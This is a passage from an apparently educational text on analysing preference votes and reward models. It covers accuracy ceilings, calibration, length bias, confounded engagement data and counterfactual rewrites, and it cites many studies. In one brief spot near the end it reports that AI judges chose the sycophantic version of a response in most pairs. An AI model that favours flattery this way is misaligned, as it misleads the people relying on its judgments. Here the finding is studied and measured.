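Ishida and colleagues show that the bias disappears if the analyst uses separate information to decide which side is more likely. The analyst can split the votes on each pair into two random halves, use one half to pick the more popular text, and measure what share of the other half chose it. This correctly gives 50% for coin tosses, but it tends to give too low a ceiling for real preferences because the first half sometimes picks the wrong text.

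Using both methods therefore gives a rough range for the ceiling. If 60% of readers prefer one text in every pair, the true ceiling for predicting one reader's choice is 60%. With 22 votes per pair, the obvious method gives about 62% on average, and splitting the votes gives about 55%. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, show that as votes accumulate, the obvious method's bias shrinks quickly for clear-cut cases but slowly for those near 50%.

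The halves can also show how reliable click labels are. For the headlines with true click rates of 1.2% and 1.0%, each half of the experiment has 1,500 views per headline, and the better headline gets the higher measured click rate 70% of the time. The two halves therefore agree only 58% of the time, far below the 77% reliability of the full experiment, which has twice as many views.

These methods require independent votes. If early upvotes attract more upvotes, both halves of the votes will reflect the same lucky start and the ceiling will look too high. The ceiling can look too low if the extra judgments come from people in a worse position to judge. Ushio and colleagues describe a set of photographs where the people who supplied the extra judgments had seen only shrunken versions. The estimated minimum error was higher than an existing model's error, which would be impossible if the estimate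 were right.

### What accuracy leaves out

Two models can have the same accuracy and still differ greatly in how useful their probabilities are. A model is *calibrated* if, among the pairs where it gives a text a 70% chance, that text wins 70% of the time. Log-likelihood, used earlier to fit the chess players' strengths, is higher when a model gives the actual winner a higher probability. The log loss is the negative log-likelihood averaged over pairs, so lower is better. It is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2.

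Here is how three simple models compare:

| Probability given to the predicted winner | Accuracy | Calibrated? | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% in every pair, with a random choice of winner | 50% | Yes | 1.00 bits |
| 70% in every pair | 70% | Yes | 0.88 bits |
| 99% in every pair | 70% | No | 2.00 bits |

The overconfident model picks the winner as often as the 70% model, but its log loss is worse than that of random guessing. This matters to an editor who wants to run an experiment whenever the model is unsure, but not to one who just publishes the predicted winner.

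Calibration alone isn't enough, as the 50% model shows. Ushio and colleagues warn that calibrated probabilities can give a badly wrong estimate of the lowest possible error. If a model is calibrated, the average probability it gives to its predicted winners is just its own accuracy, and a better model might be much more accurate.

*Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found that well-calibrated reward models also tended to be accurate, but that some models did well on only one of the two measures. *WildReward* (2026) reports that its reward model's confidence differed from its accuracy by less than 3 percentage points on average. The model's accuracy rose to 87% on the pairs with larger score differences, which were about half of the total.

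A single accuracy figure doesn't show where the errors are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared people's ratings of AI responses with scores from several kinds of models, and found that the two matched less well when responses were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them. Many errors on close pairs may be unavoidable, but many errors on pairs with a clear favorite suggest that the model could improve. A reward model's accuracy is also only a weak guide to how good a system trained with it will be.

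### Learnable by which model

The ceiling is the accuracy an ideal model could reach, but a real model may be unable to extract the information it needs from the texts. If all the answers on the gardening forum were encrypted, they would still contain the same information about the votes. Someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but an ordinary classifier would do no better than chance.

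*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* uses this kind of example to explain *usable information*, which measures how much a given family of models, called V, can learn about the labels from the texts. The definition is

usable information = lowest log loss without the texts − lowest log loss with the texts

where both minimums are over the models in V. To estimate it, the analyst trains one model on the texts and labels and another on the labels with the texts left blank, then compares their log loss on held-out data. When the order of the pairs is random, the lowest log loss without the texts is 1 bit. A model like the one in the table with a log loss of 0.88 bits has therefore extracted about 0.12 bits per pair.

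If the model family V contains every possible model, usable information equals mutual information, the standard measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If V is more limited, processing the texts, for example by decrypting them, can increase the usable information even though it adds no new information about the labels.

The true usable information can't be negative, because the definition requires that models in V be able to ignore the texts. An estimate can be negative, as it would be for the overconfident model in the table. In one experiment, four language models were trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. After ten passes through the training data, their estimated usable information had fallen to its lowest level, although their accuracy was only slightly below its peak. The models had assigned lower probabilities to many correct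 labels before they started getting them wrong, so the overfitting showed up in log loss sooner than in accuracy.

An analyst can also calculate the value for a single pair. A strongly negative value means that the model gave the losing text a high probability of winning. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, some of the most negative examples were mislabeled. With votes, a strongly negative value may mean that the label is wrong or that readers made an unusual choice.

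Whether preferences count as "learnable" depends on the kind of model and the amount of training data. On the research reports that Lv and colleagues collected, general scoring criteria written by people predicted 48.8% of the experts' majority choices. GPT-5 predicted 59.9% when asked to compare the reports directly. A smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, predicted 54.5% when asked directly, but 65.7% after it was trained, using the experts' choices, to write scoring criteria for each question.

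## Finding which features carry the accuracy

Two classifiers can reach the same pair accuracy for different reasons. Suppose the longer answer won in 1,300 (65%) of the gardening forum's 2,000 held-out pairs, and two models each pick the winner in 1,400.

| | Longer answer won (1,300 pairs) | Shorter answer won (700 pairs) | All pairs | Both kinds weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 910 right (70%) | 490 right (70%) | 70% | 70% |
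| Model B | 1,235 right (95%) | 165 right (24%) | 70% | 59% |
| "Pick the longer answer" | 1,300 right (100%) | 0 right (0%) | 65% | 50% |

Model B picks the longer answer in 1,770 of the 2,000 pairs. On a forum where the longer answer won only 35% of the time, Model B's accuracy would be about 49%, while Model A's would still be 70%. This assumes that each model stays as accurate as before on pairs where the longer answer won and on pairs where the shorter answer won.

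An analyst can test claim 3, that the classifier's accuracy comes from features a person could name, by comparing the classifier with much simpler rules, looking at the pairs where those rules fail, and removing features from the classifier.

### Simple rules first

The easiest test is to score rules that each use one feature, such as "pick the longer answer" or "pick the answer with more numerals". These rules use *surface features*, which a program can count without understanding the text. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) uses five of them for AI responses: the number of characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers, and the share of the response's words that also appear in the question. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) measures a longer list on 74,508 pairs and detects refusals with a text search. The analyst should use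 the training pairs, not the held-out ones, to decide whether each rule picks the text with more or less of the feature.

The next step is to test a logistic regression on all the surface features together, and then the full model. On the forum, the length rule might get 65%, the regression on ten surface features 67%, and the full model 70%. The surface features alone would then achieve 17 of the full model's 20 percentage points above chance.

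Two models can reach similar accuracies by being right about different pairs, so similar accuracies don't show that the full model uses the surface features. The analyst also has to compare the two models' predictions pair by pair. The surface model is wrong about 660 pairs. If the full model's errors were unrelated to the surface model's, it would get about 70% of those pairs right. If it gets only 200 of them right (30%), the two models are making many of the same mistakes, probably because they depend on similar information.

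### Pairs where the rule fails

The table's last column is the accuracy on a balanced set, in which the longer answer wins half the time. An analyst can calculate it by averaging the accuracies on the two kinds of pair, or by dropping pairs until the two kinds are equally common. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures length bias as the difference between the two accuracies, which is 71 points for model B and zero for model A.

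The same paper also balances its data on a less obvious feature, how informative each answer is. AI models judged which of two answers about an image was better, and they tended to favour the more informative answer even when it was wrong. In the original data, the wrong answer was the more informative one in 32% of pairs, and the models' accuracy was above 65%. When the researchers dropped other pairs to raise that share to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above chance.

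Balanced accuracy can be too harsh, because it penalises a model for using length even where length is good evidence. If longer answers usually win, a model should pick the longer one when nothing else favours either answer, but this lowers its accuracy on pairs where the shorter one won. Model B picks the shorter answer in only 230 pairs, but it is right in 165 of them (72%), so it has evidently learned something besides length.

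A gentler check uses pairs in which the two texts are about equally long, so length can't help predict the choice. If there are too few of these, the analyst can estimate the accuracy at equal length by fitting a curve to all the pairs. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) does this with a logistic regression of the outcome on the difference in length. In its test on pairs of moral scenarios, all the reward models tended to score the longer candidate higher, but the accuracy at equal length was within 3 percentage points of the raw accuracy. This tendency made little difference because the better and worse scenarios had almost the same average length.

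Balancing every feature at once isn't practical. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, which would leave about two held-out pairs for each.

### Taking features away

Another approach is to remove a feature from the texts and measure the accuracy again. For example, the analyst could replace every numeral in the forum's answers with a blank. If accuracy falls from 70% to 66%, either the classifier was using the numerals or the blanks themselves caused errors because it wasn't trained on text like that.

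Retraining the classifier on blanked text removes the second explanation, but it tests whether any similar classifier would need the numerals, whereas blanking alone tests whether this classifier uses them. If the retrained model gets 69.5%, other words in the answers (perhaps "inches" and "days") carry nearly all the information that the numerals did, though the original model may still have depended on the numerals.

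The analyst can also withhold the prompt from the classifier. Movva and colleagues found that a classifier based on embeddings of two AI responses predicted people's choices about as well without the prompt as with it. They suggest that responses often reveal the prompt, as when a response begins by discussing a trip to Rome for under $1,000. But the same result would occur if the classifier mostly ignored whether a response addressed the prompt, so it is worth testing the classifier on responses that are good but off topic.

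Finally, the analyst can test the classifier on feature values absent from its training data. On the forum, the analyst could train it only on answers with up to two numerals, then test it on pairs in which one answer has five or more. Readers may like one or two measurements but dislike a paragraph full of them. If so, a classifier that has learned "more numerals are better" would fail on the new pairs, while one that recognises useful instructions might not. This kind of failure actually happened with the Amazon reviews described earlier, where a length rule learned from typical reviews was mostly backwards for the most and least helpful ones.

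### Why the weights don't divide the credit

Fitting one regression with every feature and reading off the weights works badly when features are correlated, as length and useful detail usually are.

Suppose that each instruction in an answer adds exactly 10 words and nothing else affects length, so the number of instructions and the number of words are perfectly correlated. A model that adds 0.5 points per instruction then makes the same predictions as one that adds 0.05 points per word, or as any mixture of the two, and no amount of such data could distinguish them. If the correlation is 0.9 instead, the two weights can be estimated separately, but the uncertainty in each is about 2.3 times what it would be if the features were uncorrelated.

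Measurement error can make a feature look important when readers don't care about it, and more data won't fix this. Suppose readers care only about how much useful information an answer has, and length has a correlation of 0.8 with that. The analyst can't measure useful information directly and counts instructions instead. The count has a correlation of 0.71 with useful information. If the errors in the count are unrelated to length, a linear regression on standardised features gives length a weight of 0.59 and the count a weight of 0.37. Length gets the larger weight because the analyst measured it more accurately than useful information.

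People use a lot of background knowledge to infer why someone made a choice. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. We assume that small classes had something to do with it, and not that Brown comes first in the alphabet. The standard Bradley-Terry model instead treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible reason.

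The way features are labelled can affect the conclusion. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) analyses 5,168 comparisons of medical answers by clinicians and measures how well groups of features explain their votes, using a pseudo-R², which is 0 for features that don't help and 1 for perfect prediction. Length, clarity and completeness alone reached 0.588, slightly more than the safety features, while all the features together reached 0.731. The two groups' separate scores add up to far more than 0.731, so much of what they explain overlaps. The paper calls length, clarity and completeness the "Surface Signal", but clarity and completeness are the clinicians' own ratings. A complete answer to a medical question is arguably a better one, and someone who likes an answer may also rate it as clearer.

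A single weight can also hide differences between people. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, participants who asked for shorter answers in written feedback gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. The typical participant had only six conversations, too few to estimate a personal weight accurately.

### Length in reward models

Length is the surface feature researchers have studied most in reward models. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, plotted a reward model's scores for 4,000 responses against their lengths and found a strong correlation. To weaken it, they trained a second, much smaller model alongside the main one, adding noise to the small model's input so that it could learn little except length. They intended the small model to account for the effect of length so that the main model would learn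 less of it, and they discarded the small model after training.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applies several of the checks above to three datasets. In WebGPT, people compared answers to general questions. In Stack Exchange, the labels came from upvotes on technical answers. In RLCD, a program made each pair by prompting a language model for a good response and a bad one.

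| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of picking the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy after training on length-balanced pairs | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation between score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Correlation after training on length-balanced pairs | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

The reward models were more accurate than the length rule on all three datasets, so they had learned something besides length. But on WebGPT, length predicted people's choices only weakly, yet its correlation with the reward model's scores was 0.72. Singhal and colleagues also found that a reward model had favoured the longer response in the overwhelming majority of the training pairs it got confidently wrong.

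Balancing the training data removed most of the correlation with length on the first two datasets, but lowered accuracy by 8 to 9 points. Some of that loss may be harmless. If longer responses still won more often in the test pairs, a model that ignored length would be less accurate on them without being worse at assessing quality. Balancing also discarded training pairs, which may explain part of the loss. On RLCD the correlation hardly changed, perhaps because other features in those pairs correlate with length.

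They then trained language models to produce responses with high rewards, once with the learned reward model and once with a reward that depended only on how close the response was to a target length. AI judges that simulate human preferences compared the results with the starting model's responses:

| Share of comparisons won against the starting model | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
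| Trained with the learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Trained with the length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| No training, longest of eight responses | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length reward did about as well as a reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons. The last row is evidence that the judges for WebGPT and RLCD weren't simply choosing long responses. In those two settings, the longest of eight untrained responses was longer on average than the responses from the length-trained model, but won much less often. Training for length must therefore have changed the responses in some other way. Singhal and colleagues suggest that a penalty for straying too far from the starting model discouraged repetition and padding, so the easiest way to write more was to be more descriptive. On this explanation, length was partly a proxy for a real quality.

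These results describe the reward models of 2023, and newer ones don't all have the same bias toward length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a wordy version of the correct answer more than twice as long. An unbiased model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether it is concise or wordy. An older model was no better than chance when the answers had similar lengths, but usually picked the correct answer when it was wordy. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

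Other attempts to remove length bias have had similar side effects. In *Patterning in Practice*, a correction aimed only at length overshot, and the model's accuracy on a general benchmark fell from 74.0% to 64.6%. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) added a penalty for length when training a small language model. Its responses became shorter, but they also expressed more confidence and were less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Features that correlate with quality also tend to correlate with one another, so removing one can make a system depend more on the rest. An analyst who balances the data for length should therefore repeat the other checks afterwards.

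People still tend to prefer longer responses. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) finds that they favoured more verbose responses in all three datasets it compares, with the strength of the preference ranging from 0.16 to 0.34 on a scale where 0 means no preference.

### Low accuracy on creative writing

A classifier whose accuracy collapses when the obvious features are gone may have learned other features too, as a benchmark of creative writing shows. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) presents WritingPreferenceBench, which contains 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts. Twenty language models wrote poems, stories, advertisements and other texts. The researchers removed responses with serious errors, and trained annotators scored the rest for creative quality. A pair qualified if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text, the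 scores differed by at least one point on a four-point scale, and the lengths were not too different.

Four existing reward models of the usual kind, which output only a score, averaged 52.7% across the two languages. Ying and colleagues conclude that such models mostly learn to detect objective errors. But a fifth model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, which writes out its reasoning before choosing, got 81.8% on the English pairs and 73.3% on the Chinese.

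The high score shows that the better and worse texts differ in ways a model can detect, so the preferences are not random or unlearnable. The four models' average of 52.7% shows that what they had learned elsewhere did not transfer to these pairs. Nobody had trained them on this kind of comparison, and one was built to score solutions to mathematics problems. LitBench's fine-tuned models reached 78% on length-balanced stories, which suggests that models can learn preferences about fiction from suitable data.

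Written reasoning probably doesn't explain the difference either. Two other models that reason before choosing scored 56.8% and 62.5% in English, while the best ordinary reward model scored 62.6%. General-purpose AI models with strong reasoning did no better than others, and OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1%. To find out, one could train an ordinary classifier and a reasoning model on the same creative pairs and test both on new ones.

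The paper's own statistics raise doubts about its length matching. The preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. A few very long texts account for much of this gap, but the medians also differ, at 962 and 792 words. In Chinese the averages are 1,874 and 1,458. The pairs are clearly not matched for length in the usual sense, so a rule that picks the longer text might score well above 50%. Ying and colleagues compare the models with random guessing, but the length rule would have been a better baseline. Until someone tests that rule, we can't tell how much of the 81.8% could come from length.

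The results table probably contains an error too. Two of the ordinary reward models, AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, have the same English accuracy to one decimal place, both on average and in seven of the eight genres. In the eighth genre they have 48.0% and 49.0%. Two different models would hardly ever agree so closely, so someone may have copied one row over the other. This doesn't change the main result, because leaving out one of the rows raises the average only from 52.7% to 53.5%.

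At least one of the ordinary models does better than chance, contrary to the claim that they are indistinguishable from it. Its accuracy of 62.6% on 1,200 pairs is almost nine standard errors above 50%, which the averaging hid. The large swings between genres, however, may be mostly noise. AceMath-7B scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry, but nearly all the scores in that column are multiples of one eleventh, so the genre apparently has about 11 pairs, of which the model got 2 right.

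### Describing the differences in words

All these checks require the analyst to think of the features first. Some newer methods search for features automatically and describe them in plain language. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, treat this as a problem of compression: find a short list of principles that lets a language model reconstruct people's choices. The name refers to constitutional AI, in which developers write principles and a language model applies them. Their method has five steps:

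1. Show a language model one pair at a time, with the winner marked, and ask for principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. Group similar principles together.
3. Keep one principle from each group.
4. Have a language model apply each principle to the pairs, and count how often it picks the actual winner, picks the loser or doesn't apply.
5. Keep the principles with the most correct picks after subtracting the incorrect ones.

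To validate the list of principles, Findeis and colleagues gave it to a language model and measured how well the model predicted choices in new pairs. Language models already share many human preferences, and GPT-4o predicted ordinary human judgments about as well without the principles as with them, so its accuracy didn't show that the principles were any good. They therefore reversed all the labels and ran the method again. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels without principles and 66% with principles derived from 65 reversed pairs. The principles must have contained information about the labels, since the model's own preferences favored the opposite choices.

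The method was also used to look for unintended features, and the results show why an analyst should report how often a rule applies. On a set of 648 pairs, "provides a numbered list format" picked the winner 73% of the time, but it applied to only 12% of pairs. Someone who used that rule and guessed on the rest would be right about 53% of the time overall. On pairs from Chatbot Arena, choosing the response that was "overly lengthy and lacks brevity" was right only 57% of the time, but the rule applied to 97% of pairs, so using it and guessing on the rest would be right about 57% of the time overall.

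Movva and colleagues convert both responses in a pair to embeddings and subtract one from the other. They then train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network, to rebuild each of these differences from a few reusable components. It has 32 components per dataset, of which about four are active in a typical pair. The training data doesn't include which response people chose, so at this stage the autoencoder finds only the ways in which responses differ.

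A language model then looks at five pairs in which a component is strong and describes what distinguishes the two responses. To check the description, a second model uses it to label 300 other pairs, and the researchers measure the correlation between these labels and the component's values. Finally, they use logistic regression to estimate how each component relates to people's choices, controlling for the difference in word count.

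On average, about 20 of the 32 components had descriptions that passed the check, compared with 13 and 5 for two simpler ways of choosing components. With 300 pairs, a weak correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, and the average across all components was 0.33, so a description may miss much of what its component responds to.

Movva and colleagues also compared the components with the written explanations people gave for 5,000 choices. A language model judged that at least one active component matched the explanation 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive components. Three outside researchers judged 41 of 47 predictive features helpful. The team also compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets, with 50 features from each method. After controlling for length, 43 of the team's features predicted choices to a statistically significant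 degree, compared with 28 from Inverse Constitutional AI.

A description of the data doesn't by itself show what a classifier trained on them has learned. Movva and colleagues tested this for one feature, the preference on LMArena against responses that refuse a request. They reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which the feature was strongest and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on a separate safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (chance is 25%), with no measurable loss in its other abilities. So those pairs had caused much of the model's behaviour on safety. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) uses a more direct method, building such features into the reward model itself so that an analyst can trace a score back to them.

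Wojtowicz and colleagues use a language model to list reasons for choosing each option, then condense the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as "emotional depth" for films. In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, models restricted to these dimensions predicted new choices better than models restricted to random dimensions. Participants could correct what the model had inferred about them, which sometimes improved the predictions further. The dimensions may work less well for AI responses, where they captured 6% of the variation between texts, compared with 14 to 17% for dilemmas, films and wines.

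Even an accurate description can mislead someone who doesn't read the pairs behind it. In Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values and everyday advice, Movva and colleagues found that responses emphasising sustainability won 34 percentage points less often. When they read the examples, they found that the users hadn't asked about sustainability, and the annotators seemed to be rejecting off-topic advice. Someone who saw only the result might read it as hostility to environmentalism, even though 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning.

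## Testing whether a feature changes the choice

An analyst who suspects that numerals affect readers' choices on the gardening forum can add some to an answer and see whether the classifier's score rises. The analyst can also show both versions to readers and see which one they choose. It is easy to mistakenly report a change in the score as a change in readers' choices.

Reward-model scores are cheap to collect because the analyst needs only software. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) paid about $60 for a language model to rewrite some 25,000 film reviews twice, and a reward model can score such texts automatically. *RewardExplainer* (2026) tests explanations of a reward model in the same way. It strengthens a feature in the lower-scoring response, weakens it in the higher-scoring one, and checks whether the scores change as the explanation predicts.

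The analyst can't determine what readers would choose from the classifier's scores, no matter how many texts they edit. The classifier learned which features were associated with being chosen in the old data, and it will score an edited text higher for having those features, whether or not they affected readers' choices.

### A feature that only goes with popularity

Suppose that half of the forum's answers come from popular members, who beat newcomers 80% of the time because of their names. Two popular members are evenly matched, and so are two newcomers. Popular members use numerals in 60% of their answers and newcomers in 20%, but voters don't care about numerals at all. With answers paired at random, 1,200 pairs in which exactly one answer contains a numeral would look like this:

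| Author of the answer with a numeral | Author of the other answer | Pairs | Answer with a numeral won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular member | Newcomer | 600 | 480 (80%) |
| Newcomer | Popular member | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| Both popular or both newcomers | | 500 | 250 (50%) |
| All | | 1,200 | 750 (62.5%) |

A Bradley-Terry classifier whose only input is whether an answer contains a numeral would learn to add 0.51, the natural logarithm of 750/450, to the score of an answer that has one. If the analyst then adds a numeral to a newcomer's answer, the classifier gives the new version a 62.5% chance of beating the old one, but readers who saw both versions under the same name would choose each half the time.

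Matching authors by popularity, as in the third row, would fix this, but only if the forum's records show who was popular. Statisticians call a variable like popularity, which affects both the wording and the votes, a *confounder*.

### Training on confounded engagement data

Confounding is more harmful when a language model learns to write from the data. Loghmani (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, gives the example of Airbnb listings with "affordable" in the title, which may get more bookings because the places are cheap. A model trained on those records might then advertise a luxury riverside property as an "affordable log chalet".

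Loghmani tested whether this happens in practice on answers from Academia Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site about university life. Answers posted on Mondays get higher scores than answers posted on Fridays, probably because more people visit early in the week. Questions show the same pattern, and their scores follow the number of views. Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer and trained a small language model to imitate the answers. Loghmani then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of texts to make the chosen one more probable and the rejected one less so.

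After the first stage, 13.7% of the model's answers to new questions contained "Happy", close to the one in seven days that are Mondays. After DPO, 21.2% did. The greeting had hardly any advantage in the training pairs. When exactly one of the two answers came from a Monday, the Monday answer won 958 times and lost 887 times, a 52% win rate that could easily be due to chance. A run with the greeting attached to random answers would show how much of the increase came from Monday's traffic and how much from the training method.

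Held-out engagement data are little help in detecting this, because they contain the same confounding. Loghmani also trained models on click rates for single Upworthy headlines, then tested them on pairs from the site's randomised tests. The training included a penalty that discourages a model from fitting every pattern in the data. The penalty that worked best on the randomised pairs was almost three times as large as the one that worked best on held-out click rates, apparently because a weaker penalty let the model learn which months had high click rates. Training on click rates was still useful, giving an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.82 for a model trained on randomised pairs with nearly four times as many headlines.

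Loghmani's proposed correction, DeconfoundLM, estimates how much the confounders contributed to each outcome, subtracts that amount, and trains the model on what is left. It assumes that

outcome = effect of the text and other features + effect of the confounders + noise

The subtraction works only if the analyst has measured every important confounder, because the noise must average zero once the measured variables are known. The effects must also be additive, so that a word in the title adds as many bookings for a cheap cabin as for an expensive one. The version that Loghmani tested also needs an instrumental variable, which shifts the confounder and affects the outcome only through it.

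In a simulation of sports headlines, Loghmani made cheerful headlines more successful but also paired them with less popular teams. Each point of sentiment added 1 to the outcome directly and took away 1.05 through the team's popularity, so the advantage of cheerfulness disappeared from the raw figures. A model trained on those figures wrote headlines with an average sentiment of 0.49, barely above its 0.48 before this training. With the correction, the average reached 0.85, close to the 0.88 of a model trained on sentiment itself with some noise.

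That is a large improvement, but Loghmani built the simulated outcomes by adding the effects together, as the method assumes. The effects are harder to separate in real data. Upworthy's click rates varied by month, and Loghmani acknowledges that changes in the editorial staff might partly explain this. If better editors wrote better headlines in some months, subtracting the effect of the month would also remove some of the effect of wording.

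Preferences between AI responses have confounders too. In *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues list topic, style and users' objectives. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) discuss traits of individual users in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* and call for targeted interventions, which remove the need to measure every confounder.

### Making counterfactual pairs

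A *counterfactual pair* is a text and a rewritten version of it that differ, as far as possible, in one feature only. To use such pairs, the analyst should:

1. Choose one feature and define it precisely. An instruction to make an answer "more helpful" could produce more detail or just a friendlier tone.
2. Rewrite the texts, adding the feature to some and removing it from others. Reber and colleagues point out that the two effects can differ. A first measurement might help a vague answer a lot, while removing one of five measurements might make no difference.
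3. Verify that the feature changed and the others held still. In *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025), a second AI model scored original and rewritten transcripts for qualities such as confidence and sentiment, and flagged invented figures.
4. Randomise the order of the pairs and which version appears on the left, without telling readers which version is the rewrite. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) took these precautions when 129 people compared scientific findings written by humans with AI versions of them.
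5. Collect the classifier's scores and fresh human choices on the same pairs.

The third step is the hardest. *VoirDire* (2026) warns that a rewrite can pass the checks and still contain accidental changes. It argues that the checks don't have to catch every accidental change, provided the ones they miss are small compared with the intended change.

### Traces of the rewriter

Accidental changes are often large. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three AI models 86 student essays on self-driving cars, along with an expert's feedback. Even when asked only for grammar corrections or minimal edits, the models changed the essays' meaning, and they shifted different essays in the same direction. The students' own revisions were smaller and more varied. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". A model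 asked to fix the grammar dropped the "perhaps" and added that the country would be ready once it could introduce them efficiently.

If a language model adds numerals to a forum answer and also tidies its grammar, readers may choose the new version for its grammar. One safeguard is a control edit that changes about as many words but leaves the feature alone. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the AI model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they merely paraphrased a sentence, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time. Without the second figure, the first would look like evidence of gender bias. They still found a clear gender bias with this method in another task, guessing people's occupations from their biographies. On the forum, the analyst could test whether readers choose the version with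 numerals over the original more often than they choose a plain paraphrase over it.

Reber and colleagues' solution is to rewrite each text twice and compare the two rewrites, ignoring the original. For a text that has the feature, the effect is

score after removing the feature and restoring it − score after removing it

and for a text without it,

score after adding the feature − score after adding it and removing it again

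Both versions in each comparison have been through the rewriter, so its habits should cancel out.

The researchers tested this on film reviews, using a feature that shouldn't matter to a reward model: whether the review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One of these, beginning "It wsa great to see smoe", scored −7.6. When they asked GPT-4o to make it start with a consonant, it also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. When they asked for a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect. Across the whole set, the error from using one rewrite grew as they added more typos, but the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero.

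The rewriter's accidental changes cancel only if they don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and they affect the score equally whether or not the text has the feature. Typo fixes probably meet the first condition. Changes made while altering length may not, because a model might add examples when it lengthens an answer and delete caveats when it shortens one. Reber and colleagues also acknowledge that judging a rewrite's quality is ultimately subjective. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) instead uses the internal representation of the model that generated a text to estimate a feature's effect.

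When Reber and colleagues applied double rewriting to leading reward models, length had a much smaller effect than a simple comparison of long and short responses suggested. They didn't ask people to choose, so their results concern only the reward models.

### Comparing models with people

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between AI responses with more and less of a given feature. They tested five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). They used 100 questions for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, those for sycophancy expressed an opinion ("Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?"), and those for vagueness were about language technology. GPT-4o wrote a response to each question, rewrote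 it to increase the feature, and rewrote it again to reduce the feature. Each pair consisted of the two rewrites.

Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Four reward models scored the same pairs, and three general-purpose AI models also judged them. The table gives the reward models' results before and after the correction that Bharadwaj and colleagues propose. "Disagreement" is how often a model's choice differed from the human majority's.

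| Feature increased | Reward models chose it | People chose it | Change in the models' rate after correction | Change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About as often | −10.0 points | +4.7 points |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | −15.2 | −3.4 |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often | −29.8 | −22.7 |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | −25.8 | −17.0 |
| Sycophancy | Slightly less often than people | About 50% | −7.9 | +3.8 |

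People usually chose the shorter version of a response, although the scores alone suggested that making a response longer would improve its chances. Their preference wasn't strong, since the reported agreement rate implies that only 14 of the 89 length pairs with a clear majority were unanimous.

Two sets of choices can also have similar overall rates but differ on individual pairs. The reward models and people chose the sycophantic version about equally often, but they disagreed on 41% of the pairs. On jargon they disagreed more than half the time, compared with about 49% expected from unrelated choices with the same overall rates. The general-purpose AI judges chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs.

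The vagueness result is the least secure. Because the questions needed specialist knowledge, three of the researchers judged those pairs, and they knew what the study was about. The instructions for making a response less vague also required GPT-4o to go into more depth on the most relevant point, so the judges may have preferred the specific version because it was more informative.

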